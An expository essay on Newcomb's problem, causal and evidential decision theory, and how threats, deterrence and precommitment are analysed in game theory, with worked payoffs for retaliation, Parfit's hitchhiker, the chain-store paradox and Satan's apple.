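# Newcomb-like problems and precommitment in strategic interaction

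## Newcomb's problem, threats and acting on a forecast

A Newcomb problem is a choice whose payoff depends on an earlier forecast of that choice, which the choice cannot now affect. Philosophers have argued about such problems since 1969, mostly through one puzzle about two boxes of money. By then, game theorists were already studying threats, promises, and the steps people take to make others believe them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the situations that game theory studies as those in which each agent's best action depends on expectations about the others. The two subjects overlap when someone acts on a guess about what you will do later, such as a lender guessing whether you will repay or a rival guessing whether you would fight back. In such cases you can benefit from being the kind of agent who will follow through at a loss, even though you have already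 received or missed that benefit by the time you have to act.

### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought up the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation, and his 1969 article, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice", made it famous.

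In front of you are a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time ago a forecaster, whom the literature usually calls the predictor, examined you and guessed which you would do. The opaque box was then filled if the forecaster expected you to take it alone, and left empty if the forecaster expected you to take both. You know all this, including that the forecaster is usually right.

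| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) spells out several conditions that most tellings leave unstated. You get ample time to think after the forecaster has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might have influenced the forecast. You care only about the money, and you play once, so you have no reputation to build. Nothing you know about yourself suggests that the forecaster is more or less accurate about you than about other people. This last condition is easy to break by accident. Suppose a philosophy student knows that the forecaster asked her only what she studies, and that nearly all philosophy students take both boxes. She can then work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses, which removes the puzzle.

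Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked thought the right answer was obvious, but that they split about evenly over which answer it was. Opinion was still divided in a 2020 survey of professional philosophers, in which 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one.

### Two ways of weighing an act

Both answers can claim support from the standard account of rational choice, on which an agent picks the act with the highest expected utility. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. To get an act's expected utility, take each state the world might be in, multiply the utility of doing the act in that state by the probability of the state if one does the act, and add up the results:

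EU(A) = Σ P(S if A) × U(A and S)

An option that is better in every possible outcome can still be the wrong choice if the probabilities of those outcomes depend on what is chosen. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has no fun, and she values passing at 1 and failing at −8. If she doesn't study, she has fun, and she values passing at 5 and failing at −2. Whether she passes or fails, she would be better off not having studied. But she is 90% confident of passing if she studies and only 20% confident if she doesn't. Her expected utility is therefore 0.1 if she studies and −0.6 if she doesn't, so she should study.

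Studying both causes the student to pass and is evidence that she will, so her case doesn't settle what "if" means. In evidential decision theory (EDT), "if" means ordinary conditional probability, or how likely the state is given that one does the act.

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S)

An agent who follows EDT picks the act that would be the best news.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells the agent to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed what the act cannot influence. It has several formulations, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets side by side. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 to use the probability of a conditional, "if I were to do A, then S would obtain". David Lewis's version of 1981 gets by without such conditionals. He asks the agent to consider every hypothesis K about how the things she cares about do and do not depend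 causally on what she does now, and to weight each by her plain, unconditional probability for it:

U(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K and A)

The only two such hypotheses that matter in Newcomb's problem are that the box contains the million whatever you do and that it is empty whatever you do.

Now let the forecaster be right with probability p, for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, and let utility go with dollars. For a follower of EDT the two acts are worth

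V(one box) = p × 1,000,000

V(two boxes) = (1 − p) × 1,001,000 + p × 1,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

The first is larger when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, or p exceeds 0.5005, so a forecaster only slightly better than a coin toss is enough. At p = 0.9 the figures are 900,000 and 101,000. The threshold is close to one half because the visible prize is much smaller than the hidden one. If the hidden prize were only ten times the visible one, the threshold would be 0.55.

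Nozick thought the puzzle needed a forecaster who is almost certain to be right, and presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Neal doubts this and expects many people would still take one. EDT favors taking one box at that accuracy, with an expected payoff of 600,000 against 401,000 for taking both.

For a follower of CDT, let q be your probability that the million is already in the box.

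U(one box) = q × 1,000,000

U(two boxes) = q × 1,001,000 + (1 − q) × 1,000 = q × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Taking both boxes yields exactly 1,000 more than taking one, whatever q is. The accuracy p does not appear in the sum, so improving the forecaster cannot change the answer.

One can reach the same conclusion without probabilities. One act dominates another if it does better in every state, and in the table above taking both boxes does better by $1,000 in each column. The student who did not want to study also reasoned from dominance, but her reasoning failed because whether she studied affected which column she would be in. Dominance therefore applies only when the states are independent of the acts. Followers of CDT and EDT disagree about what kind of independence this requires, and each side thinks the other is repeating the student's mistake. Followers of CDT require causal independence,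 so they accept the argument for taking both boxes, since the choice does not affect what the boxes contain. Followers of EDT reject it because they require probabilistic independence, and a one-boxer is much more likely than a two-boxer to be facing a full box.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the appeal of the causal view with a story about a friend who helped to fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether or not the million is there. You know her advice before she gives it, so it is hard to see why you should wait for her, or why it should matter whether she exists. Stalnaker (1980), in the printed version of his letter to Lewis, adds a remark about regret. If you took both boxes, you should bet that you missed the million, and if you took one, you should bet that you got it. But that is no reason to wish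 you had chosen differently, because a different choice would have changed only the fair odds, not the facts. The obvious objection is that people who take one box nearly always get the million.

The theories conflict once the forecaster's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. Neal argues that a forecaster with data on past players could beat that figure by sorting people into groups and predicting that each person will do what their group usually does, since groups differ on average in almost everything. He thinks one should take both boxes in that case. The philosopher Arif Ahmed has called Newcomb's problem science fiction that no real person will ever face, which may be true when the forecaster is near-perfect. But forecasts about as accurate as the ones Neal describes are common in ordinary dealings between people, and much conflict depends on them.

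### The opponent as forecaster

Suppose an opponent is deciding whether to attack you, and will hold back if she expects you to retaliate. Once she has attacked, retaliating would leave you worse off and repair nothing. The opponent is in the forecaster's position, being left in peace corresponds to the million, and what you would save by not retaliating corresponds to the thousand. People who would retaliate tend to be left in peace, much as one-boxers tend to find the box full. The two problems are similar enough that Broadview Press' *The Paradox of Deterrence* (2011), a companion to a textbook, introduces Newcomb's problem under that heading, as a game against a computer that can predict your move.

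Threats differ from Newcomb's problem in two ways. The opponent has interests of her own, while the forecaster with the boxes wants nothing in particular. You also retaliate only after seeing the attack, so you already know how the opponent acted on her forecast, and if the forecast deterred her, you never have to act at all. Cases in which the agent knows, when acting, how the forecaster responded are called transparent, after a version of the puzzle with see-through boxes. Neal notes that followers of EDT and of CDT widely agree that one should take both boxes in that version.

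Game theorists have their own tools for such situations. A game tree sets out the moves in order: each branching point belongs to one player, each branch is something that player could do, and each path ends in a payoff for everyone. A plan is a full instruction for what to do in every situation that may arise, including situations that the plan itself is meant to prevent. (The usual word in game theory is "strategy".)

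A general holds a position with a river behind him and one bridge across it. The enemy moves first and either advances or stays put. If the enemy advances, the general either fights or retreats over the bridge. He most wants to be left alone, but if attacked he would rather retreat than fight. The enemy prefers to advance if the general will retreat, and to stay put if he will fight.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, in which each plan is a best reply to the others. This game has two. In one, the enemy advances and the general plans to retreat. In the other, the general plans to fight if attacked, and the enemy stays put. The second is an equilibrium because the general's plan does him no harm if nobody attacks.

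The second equilibrium still looks suspicious, and backward induction shows what is wrong with it. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe the method as settling the last moves in the game first, treating those as given, and working back towards the start. Here the general moves last, and he would retreat if attacked. The enemy foresees this and advances, so only the first equilibrium survives. In 1965 the game theorist Reinhard Selten made the underlying requirement precise with the idea of subgame perfection. The players' plans must form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the tree that could be played as a game of its own, including parts that play never reaches.

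A threat is credible if the threatened party has reason to expect the other to carry it out. While the bridge stands, "I will fight" is not credible. In *Strategic moves and commitment*, Collins gives the general rule that a threat does not influence the other player if carrying it out would hurt the threatener too much.

So the general burns the bridge. This is precommitment, a step taken now that removes a later option or attaches a penalty to it. The general can no longer retreat, so his last move can only be to fight, and an enemy who reasons back from there stays put. The general has done better by making his own options worse. The example comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) summarises it alongside the example of a politician who makes a public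 promise that would be embarrassing to break. Such tactics work only if the commitment is irreversible or can be undone only with heavy losses. Collins adds that the commitment must also be observable, because it cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it.

People use the same devices on themselves. Nozick collected several in his Tanner Lectures, *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision*, drawing on the work of George Ainslie. Odysseus ties himself to the mast, which removes an option. Someone trying to resist a temptation bets that she will hold out, which makes giving in cost her money. Someone who knows he will feel lazy on the night of a concert buys his tickets months ahead, because he will hate to waste them. Nozick also describes adopting a principle, such as never eating snacks between meals. Each snack then stands for all of them, so breaking the principle once carries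 the disutility of always breaking it. Nozick thought people could alter the utilities of their acts in this way, though not too often, and he left open how they do it.

Once someone is in front of the boxes, it is too late to precommit, because the forecaster has already made the prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a defender of CDT can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the forecaster arrives, while holding that one-boxing itself is still irrational when the time comes. A general who never had a bridge to burn is in a similar position. A firm intention to fight would have protected him, but he has no reason to act on it once the enemy is across the field.

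Whether that gap is acceptable depends on whether rationality is a standard for single acts, whole plans, or the procedure that produces them. If it applies to single acts, each judged at its own moment with the past taken as given, the gap is just an awkward fact about the world. If it applies to plans, one that includes fighting back may be the best available at the start, and a reason for adopting it might also be a reason for carrying it out. Some theories apply the standard to the procedure. Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if settling the output of her decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted, including in the forecaster's prediction. The Alignment Forum's article *Newcomb's Problem* gives the rule for the wider family of such theories, under which the agent takes one box.

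## One choice of a plan or a sequence of choices

Someone who threatens to retaliate faces two choices, one before the attack and one after it. Game theorists can represent these separately in a game tree, or use a table in which each player chooses a complete plan at the start and then only follows it. A threat looks more rational in the table than in the tree, and much of the dispute about deterrence is over which representation describes the choice that has to be rational.

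### From a tree to a table

An attacker and a defender play a game. The attacker moves first and either attacks or holds back. If he attacks, the defender either retaliates or yields. The payoffs, with the attacker's first, are (0, 0) if he holds back, (10, −50) if he attacks and she yields, and (−100, −60) if he attacks and she retaliates. Once he attacks, the defender loses at least 50 whatever she does. Retaliating lowers her payoff by another 10 and turns the attacker's gain of 10 into a loss of 100.

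Writing a sequence of choices as one choice requires the idea of a plan, which the mathematician Émile Borel described in a short paper in 1921. John von Neumann built a general theory on it in 1928. He reasoned that a player loses nothing by choosing a plan before play begins, because the plan can specify a move for each situation she might meet, including a reply to anything she might see the other side do. Since nobody has observed anything before play begins, each player has to choose a plan without knowing what the others have chosen. Any game, however long, can therefore be written as a single round in which everyone picks a plan at the same time. Von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern called this the normal form of the game in 1944.

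The attacker and the defender have one decision each, with two options, so each has two plans:

| | Defender plans to retaliate if attacked | Defender plans to yield if attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker holds back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Attacker attacks | −100, −60 | 10, −50 |

Two of the four cells are Nash equilibria. In one, the attacker attacks and the defender plans to yield. He would lose 10 by holding back instead, and she would lose 10 by retaliating. In the other, he holds back and she plans to retaliate. He would lose 100 by attacking, and she would gain nothing by switching to a plan to yield, since she never has to use either plan. The remaining cells are unstable, because an attacker who expects the defender to yield will not hold back, and one who expects her to retaliate will not attack. (She need not even be certain to retaliate. If she would do so with a probability of 1/11,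 an attack is worth nothing to him on average.)

The defender gets 0 in the equilibrium with the threat and −50 in the other, so she has an obvious reason to prefer the first. But her plan to retaliate has a flaw that is visible even in the table. If the attacker holds back, she gets 0 whether she plans to retaliate or to yield. If he attacks, the plan to retaliate leaves her 10 worse off than the plan to yield. Game theorists call the plan to retaliate weakly dominated, because it never does better than the plan to yield and sometimes does worse.

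### What Selten put back

Backward induction leaves only the equilibrium in which the attacker attacks. After an attack, the defender chooses between payoffs of −50 and −60, so she yields. The attacker foresees this and chooses between 10 for attacking and 0 for not attacking, so he attacks. The defender ends up 50 worse off than in the other equilibrium.

The threat can be part of an equilibrium in the table because each plan only has to be best as judged from the start. At that point, an event with a probability of zero doesn't affect the defender's expected payoff, so she can plan any response to it without lowering that payoff. The attack is such an event in the threat equilibrium, but only because her planned response deters the attacker.

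Under Selten's requirement of subgame perfection, the defender's plan must also be best in the part of the tree that begins with her move after an attack. That part is itself a small game with one player and two options, and a plan to retaliate is not best there.

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives Thomas Schelling much of the credit for this development. Reducing a game to a table tends to hide questions about timing and information, and Schelling's bargaining examples often depended on those questions. In a 1964 paper, Selten wrote that Schelling had raised important problems about how people commit to threats and promises, and that the game theory of the day, which mostly studied coalitions, had assumed these problems away. Selten published his first version of perfection a year later.

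Suppose instead that the defender secretly sets a machine either to retaliate or to do nothing, at the same time as the attacker makes his choice, and that she cannot change the setting afterwards. The table for this game is the same as before. But the defender now has no choice left to make after an attack, so only the whole tree counts as a game of its own, and both equilibria are subgame perfect. The table alone therefore doesn't show whether the defender will have to decide under attack or has left the matter to a machine. Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) makes the general point that subgame perfection cannot be detected in the normal form, which is therefore an inadequate representation for studying the problem.

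That conclusion goes against a long tradition. *The normal form is not sufficient* (2001) describes a principle that has dominated game theory, which is that the payoff table contains everything needed to solve the game. The usual defence is von Neumann's reasoning about choosing plans at the start. That reasoning seems right about what players *could* do, but it gives the defender no reason to stick to the plan when she reaches the point where it hurts her. Unless she has bound herself somehow, she will be free to reconsider.

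Selten's 1975 paper also tightened his earlier requirement of subgame perfection. That requirement does not rule out setting the secret machine to retaliate, even though doing so is never better for the defender than leaving it idle. His new concept, perfect equilibrium, tests plans against a small chance of mistakes. If the attacker attacks by accident with some small probability ε, the defender loses 60ε on average with a machine set to retaliate and 50ε with an idle one. The threat therefore fails the new test even when a machine would carry it out.

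If the defender sets the machine first and lets the attacker see it, he holds back when it is set to retaliate and attacks when it is not, so she does best to set it to retaliate. She gains 50 by moving earlier and in the open, although the options and outcomes are the same as before. This is ordinary precommitment, which needs no forecaster because the attacker can look at the machine.

### An attacker who acts on a forecast

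Von Neumann's table assumes that no player has information about the plan another has picked. An attacker with a forecast does have some, though it may be wrong. Let him follow a simple rule, attacking if the forecast is that the defender will yield and holding back if the forecast is that she will retaliate. The forecast is right with probability p for defenders of both sorts. A defender who is going to retaliate then suffers an attack only when the forecast is wrong, and a defender who is going to yield suffers one only when it is right:

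V(plan to retaliate) = p × 0 + (1 − p) × (−60) = 60p − 60

V(plan to yield) = p × (−50) + (1 − p) × 0 = −50p

The plan to retaliate does better when 110p exceeds 60, or when p exceeds 6/11 (about 0.545). At an accuracy of 0.9, its expected payoff is −6, compared with −45 for the alternative.

A Newcomb problem with prizes in the same proportion, 10 in the open box and 50 in the closed one, would have a threshold of 0.6. The defender's threshold is lower because a one-boxer gives up the smaller prize every time, whereas a retaliator gives up her 10 only if the attacker has misjudged her. This happens less often as the forecast becomes more accurate.

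Von Neumann himself sometimes reasoned as though each player's plan were visible to the other side. His theory of games put great weight on the value that a player can guarantee herself, and to calculate it he in effect assessed each plan by the other side's reply to it. This is hard to reconcile with his own argument that players choose in ignorance of each other. Assessed by the attacker's best reply, the plan to retaliate is worth 0 to the defender and the plan to yield is worth −50, the same values as with a forecaster who is never wrong.

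The result of the comparison depends on when the defender adopts her plan. If she adopts it before the forecast, the plan can help cause the attacker to hold back, so a follower of CDT can endorse it. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) note in *Functional Decision Theory* that a follower of CDT would also eagerly accept a binding commitment to take one box if it took effect before the prediction.

Suppose the forecast has been made and the attacker has decided whether to attack, but the defender doesn't know his decision when she sets the secret machine. She then faces a version of Newcomb's problem. Let q be her probability that he has decided to attack. A follower of CDT values retaliation at −60q and yielding at −50q, so she sets the machine to yield whatever q is. A follower of EDT uses the expected values that depend on p, so she sets it to retaliate when p is above 6/11.

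The likeness has a limit, because Newcomb's forecaster follows a fixed rule and loses nothing by being wrong. The attacker gains 10 if he attacks a defender who yields and loses 100 if he attacks one who retaliates, so he has to ask whether the forecast is good enough to act on. Suppose he starts with even odds, thinking that half of all defenders would retaliate. After a forecast of "will yield", his probability that the defender will in fact yield is p. An attack is then worth

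10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

to him, which is positive only if p exceeds 10/11, or about 0.909. With a less accurate forecast he does better to hold back from everyone.

In the earlier comparison, the attacker acts against his own interest when the accuracy p is between 6/11 and 10/11. A sensible attacker would leave both retaliators and yielders alone, so both would get 0. In that range the defender benefits from retaliators being common, but it makes no difference whether she is one of them. Once p passes 10/11, the forecast affects the attacker's decision. Just above that point, the plan to retaliate is worth about −5 and the plan to yield about −45.

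Much depends on the starting odds. If the attacker thinks that nine in ten defenders would yield, a forecast of "will yield" is worth acting on once p exceeds 10/19 (about 0.526), which is below the defender's threshold of 6/11. The analogy with Newcomb's problem is therefore close where most people would back down or forecasts are very good, but much weaker where forecasts are middling and the attacker already has reason to fear every defender.

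### Twenty towns

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, showed that a common-sense objection to backward induction is harder to defend than it looks when the number of rounds is fixed. The objection is that real threats are seldom made only once, so a defender who retaliates today may escape attack tomorrow.

A chain store has branches in twenty towns. One town at a time, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain store gets 5. If the competitor enters, the chain store either shares the market, which gives each 2, or starts a price war, which gives each 0. All the players know these payoffs and can see what happened in earlier towns.

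In the twentieth town, the chain store has no later competitors to deter, so it will share the market, and the twentieth competitor enters. A price war in the nineteenth town could only serve to deter the twentieth competitor, who will enter regardless, so the chain store shares there too, and the nineteenth competitor enters. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Every competitor enters, the chain store never fights, and its total payoff is 20 × 2 = 40.

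Few people running a chain store would play like that. The obvious alternative is to fight every entrant in the first seventeen towns and share the market in the last three. If competitors expect this and stay out of the first seventeen, the chain store makes 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Even if ten of them enter anyway and meet a price war, it makes 7 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 41, which is still more than 40.

Selten called the clash between the plausible way to play and the game-theoretic one a "disturbing disagreement", but he did not conclude that the induction contains a mistake. He thought that explaining what people do requires a theory of limited rationality, and he sketched one in which people reach decisions at three levels: by routine, by imagining how events might unfold, and by explicit reasoning. Explicit reasoning produces the induction argument, but a person who finds no fault in the argument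 may still act on a decision reached at another level. On this view, the deterrent policy reflects how people make decisions and does not change the standard of rationality.

He may have conceded too much. Suppose the chain store has fought in each of the first four towns, and you are the fifth competitor. By the induction argument, none of those price wars should have happened, and you should still expect the chain store to share the market with you because it always does what its payoffs favour. But the first four competitors expected the same and were wrong, so you have reason to doubt it.

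In *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, Rosenthal (1981) proposed treating such games as one-person decision problems. Each player assigns a probability to every later move, as she would to the weather, and then works backwards using those probabilities. In a price war, the chain store earns 2 less than it would by sharing the market, but it earns 3 more for each later competitor who stays out as a result. A price war is therefore worthwhile if it keeps out, on average, more than two-thirds of one later competitor, a condition that is easy to meet when many towns remain. Reputation models, such as that of David Kreps and Robert Wilson, reach a similar result within equilibrium theory. In these models, competitors assign a small probability to the chain store liking to fight, and an early price war raises that probability.

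Both repairs work by giving the price war good effects, which a follower of CDT can count like any others. Neither helps in the last town, where the chain store is in the same position as the defender in the one-off game. An entrant is already in the market, and there are no later entrants to deter.

### What the agent knows when she acts

The agent cannot see the forecaster's response in Newcomb's problem, but she can see it after an attack. In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, she can both see the response and welcome it. You are stranded in the desert with no money on you, and a driver who cares only about being paid comes by. He will take you to town if he expects you to pay him $1,000 once you are there, and otherwise he will leave you to die. He is good at predicting what people will do, and you have no way to bind yourself to paying. If your life is worth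 $1,000,000 to you, being rescued and paying is worth $999,000, being rescued and not paying is worth $1,000,000, and being left behind is worth $0.

If the driver is right with probability p, someone who will pay has an expected payoff of p × 999,000, and someone who will not pay has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 1,000,000. Paying is the better plan once p is slightly above one half. At p = 0.9, the expected payoff is 899,100 for paying and 100,000 for not paying.

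Now you are in town and can either pay the driver or walk away. A follower of CDT holds the rescue fixed and keeps the $1,000. A follower of EDT also keeps it, although in Newcomb's problem she gave up $1,000 for the sake of good news. Here paying would bring her no good news, because she already knows that the driver rescued her, and the probability of the rescue is 1 whether or not she pays. Once she is certain of the state, EDT's conditional probabilities equal CDT's unconditional ones, and both theories assign each act its value in that state, which is 999,000 for paying and 1,000,000 for not paying. A driver who can foresee this leaves followers of both theories in the desert.

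The same holds for the defender after an attack. She knows that it has happened, so retaliating is worth −60 and yielding −50 on either theory. The cases line up as follows, assuming a forecast accurate enough to make the costly plan worthwhile:

| What the agent knows about the forecaster's response | Example | CDT when acting | EDT when acting | Better plan at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | Newcomb's problem | take both boxes | take one box | take one box |
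| Known, and in her favour | Parfit's hitchhiker | don't pay | don't pay | pay |
| Known, and against her | Retaliation | yield | yield | retaliate |

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem belongs in the second row if the agent sees a full box and in the third if she sees an empty one. The toxin puzzle belongs with the hitchhiker problem. In the toxin puzzle, a rich person pays people for intending to drink something nasty, whether or not they go on to drink it.

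The hitchhiker and the defender differ in how often they have to carry out their plans. If the forecast is 90% accurate, a hitchhiker who is going to pay gets a ride, and has to pay for it, nine times in ten. A defender who is going to retaliate is attacked one time in ten. As the forecast approaches perfect accuracy, the hitchhiker almost always has to pay and the defender almost never has to retaliate. The defender therefore loses less by having her plan, but it is harder to justify when she has to carry it out. The hitchhiker can at least think of the $1,000 as the price of her ride, whereas the defender has received nothing. If she was going to retaliate, the attack means that the forecast was wrong about her, and carrying out her plan means losing another 10 after it has already failed to prevent the attack.

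Once the defender knows whether the attack is coming, CDT and EDT both imply that she should yield, so choosing between them will not settle whether she should retaliate. They still differ when she has to set her machine before she knows. The dispute about deterrence is chiefly between people who judge the act, given everything she now knows, and people who judge the plan that the act belongs to. Yudkowsky and Soares offer the hitchhiker as a case in which CDT and EDT both do worse than FDT.

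## The causal view of choice and of binding oneself

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a defender who has been attacked yields, and a rescued hitchhiker leaves without paying. CDT also implies that, a day earlier, both should have bought a device that would remove this choice. Proponents of CDT see no inconsistency, because buying the device and yielding are different acts with different effects.

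### Judging acts by their effects

In *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, Gibbard and Harper (1981) start from the idea that a sensible person weighing a major decision asks what would happen if she performed each act open to her. Her answers are conditionals, and Gibbard and Harper follow Stalnaker in using the probabilities of these conditionals to calculate what each act is worth.

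They call a state causally independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold given the first act exactly when it would hold given the second. The million passes this test. If it is in the box, it would be there whichever option you took, and the same goes for its absence. Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, sets out the derivation with utilities of 0, 10, 100 and 101 for the four possible sums, so that a thousand dollars means more to someone with nothing than to someone who already has a million. Let μ be your probability that the million is there. Then

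U(one box) = 100μ

U(two boxes) = 101μ + 10(1 − μ) = 91μ + 10

The expected utility of taking both boxes is higher by 10 − 9μ, where μ is your probability that the million is there. This advantage falls from 10 to 1 as μ rises from 0 to 1, but it is always positive, so the argument for taking both boxes still holds when utility is not proportional to dollars.

The friend who has looked inside the boxes makes the same point without arithmetic, since she would advise taking both whatever she saw. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) finds two-boxing most tempting when the forecaster is your long-dead great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time and left the boxes in the attic for you to open on your eighteenth birthday. Evidential decision theory (EDT) still favours one box, with an expected $800,000 against $201,000 for both. But it is hard to see what leaving a thousand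 dollars in the attic would achieve.

CDT also easily handles cases that involve no forecaster. Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Giving up cigarettes would be good news about your genes but would not protect you from cancer. Lewis called choosing acts for the sake of such news "managing the news", and thought it irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts efficacious acts with merely auspicious ones. It also reports a 1999 result by James Joyce, whose axioms about preference lead to CDT or to EDT depending on how one interprets the probability in the formula. The axioms alone therefore cannot show which theory is right.

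Carlsmith ends up rejecting the causal view because of a case with two identical deterministic programs in separate rooms, each of which can send the other a million dollars or take a thousand for itself. Whatever one does, the other will do too. Neither can affect the other, so CDT favours taking the thousand, and each program ends up with a thousand when it could have had a million. Defenders of the causal view accept this verdict, just as they accept that one should take both boxes even when the forecaster is certain to be right. Someone who takes one box from such a forecaster gets a million for sure, but on the causal view she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both.

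### What being bound is worth

Suppose a forecaster will examine you tomorrow and will be right with probability 0.9. Tonight somebody offers, for a fee, to bind you to taking one box. If you accept, you can expect $900,000. If you decline and follow CDT, you know you will take both boxes and can expect $101,000. You should therefore be willing to pay up to $799,000. This is ordinary causal reasoning, since the binding will affect tomorrow's forecast.

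For a forecaster of accuracy p, the most you should pay is

2,000,000p − 1,001,000

which is $199,000 at an accuracy of 0.6 and nothing at 0.5005. EDT begins to favour one box at that same accuracy, because both calculations compare 1,000,000p, the expected payoff of taking one box, with 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p, the expected payoff of taking both. But above that accuracy a follower of EDT would pay nothing for this binding, since she would take one box anyway. If the forecaster can see the binding and so cannot be wrong about you once you accept it, the most that a follower of CDT should pay at p = 0.9 rises to $899,000.

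The day after the forecast, you should pay nothing to bind yourself. Binding yourself then would cost you $1,000 without changing what is in the opaque box, so somebody would have to pay you to do it.

You might not know which side of the forecast you are on. Let r be your probability that the examination is still to come. Binding yourself then has an expected gain, before any fee, of

r × 799,000 − (1 − r) × 1,000 = 800,000r − 1,000

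This is positive when r exceeds 1/800. A follower of CDT who expects to meet a forecaster therefore has good reason to bind herself early, even if she strongly suspects it is too late.

The defender's position is similar. If the attacker acts on a forecast that is 90% accurate, a plan to retaliate was worth −6 to her and a plan to yield was worth −45, so she should pay up to 39 for a machine that will retaliate for her. After an attack, the same machine would only leave her 10 worse off.

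On the causal theorist's view, as Carlsmith presents it, her willingness to pay does not show that retaliating was rational all along. If a rich and powerful being offered you millions to believe that Paris is in Ohio, it might be worth acquiring the belief, but the belief would still be false. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent who failed to prepare for the forecaster may have made a mistake, but she can still choose rationally in the resulting situation.

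### An agent that rewrites its own rule

Some agents might be able to bind themselves without a machine or contract by changing the rule they use to make choices. A program might be able to do this, and so might a person with unusual self-command. CDT judges changing the rule by its effects, like any other act, so an agent who follows CDT should choose the rule whose adoption would have the best effects.

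Suppose she writes her new rule on Monday. One forecaster scanned her brain on Sunday, and another will scan it on Tuesday. The rule will affect what Tuesday's forecaster finds, so she should write that she takes one box from him. It cannot affect Sunday's scan, so she should write that she takes both boxes from Sunday's forecaster. Writing that she takes only one would cost her $1,000 without changing his forecast. This holds even if he waits until Wednesday to fill the box, provided he uses only the old scan, because what matters is the date of the evidence.

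In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, dxu says that people call the rewritten theory "Son-of-CDT", and that the agent still takes both boxes from the earlier forecaster, even if that forecaster could foresee the rewriting. She may therefore face two equally accurate forecasters who offer the same sums, and expect $900,000 from one and $101,000 from the other because they examined her on different days. dxu thinks this is not sane behaviour, and concludes that a follower of CDT cannot repair herself.

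A causal theorist can reply that this is not a flaw. People insure houses before they burn down, not after, and nobody thinks them confused. Still, the rewritten rule is strange, because an agent who didn't know its history would find no reason in it to treat Monday as special.

The date of a commitment also matters for threats. If the defender rewrites her decision rule on Monday, she will retaliate against a rival who predicts her response from information he gathers after that. She will yield to a rival who relies on older information, and he will attack if that information is good enough to predict this. She can protect herself from him only by getting him to reassess her with newer information.

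### A fault in the theory or in the circumstances

Wanting to be bound often does not count against an agent's theory of choice. Odysseus expects the Sirens to distort his judgement, so on any sensible theory he should have himself tied up. The harder cases are those in which an agent wants to be bound even though it expects to stay clear-headed and keep the same values.

*Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003) presents such a case without a forecaster. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. She likes apple, but she will be expelled from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) adds numbers to the story. The first piece is half the apple, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. Each piece's value to Eve equals its fraction of the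 apple, and expulsion is worth −10. Satan halves the wait before each new offer, so the offers take two minutes in total.

Suppose Eve is sure that taking or refusing one piece will not affect which others she takes. If she is going to take infinitely many of the others, she will be expelled anyway and may as well take this piece too. If she is going to take only finitely many, taking this one will not get her expelled. Either way she should take it, and the same reasoning applies to every piece. So she eats the whole apple and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9, when she would have had 0 if she had refused every piece.

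Resolving to stop after a million pieces does not help, because she has the same reason to take the next one as she had to take the first. If she can bind herself irrevocably, she can pick some large number and stay in the Garden. But the binding has to be extraordinarily firm. Jamie Dreier pointed out that if she had even a one-in-ten-million chance of slipping at each later piece, independently of the others, she would be practically certain to slip infinitely often.

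Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve is rational throughout. Agents like her, they write, suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They considered adding rules for whole sequences of choices but decided that such rules could not govern anyone's choices, since people face their decisions one at a time. They compare Eve to an endless row of advisers in separate cubicles, each advising on a single piece. Adviser 37 cannot influence the others, so the best he can do for Eve is to recommend taking piece 37.

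Meacham rejects a general principle that he draws from this conclusion, namely that a counterintuitive result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves. He objects that an agent who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem. That she would do well there does not justify the theory's advice to an agent who cannot bind herself. Meacham does accept a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result that no theory could avoid without binding.

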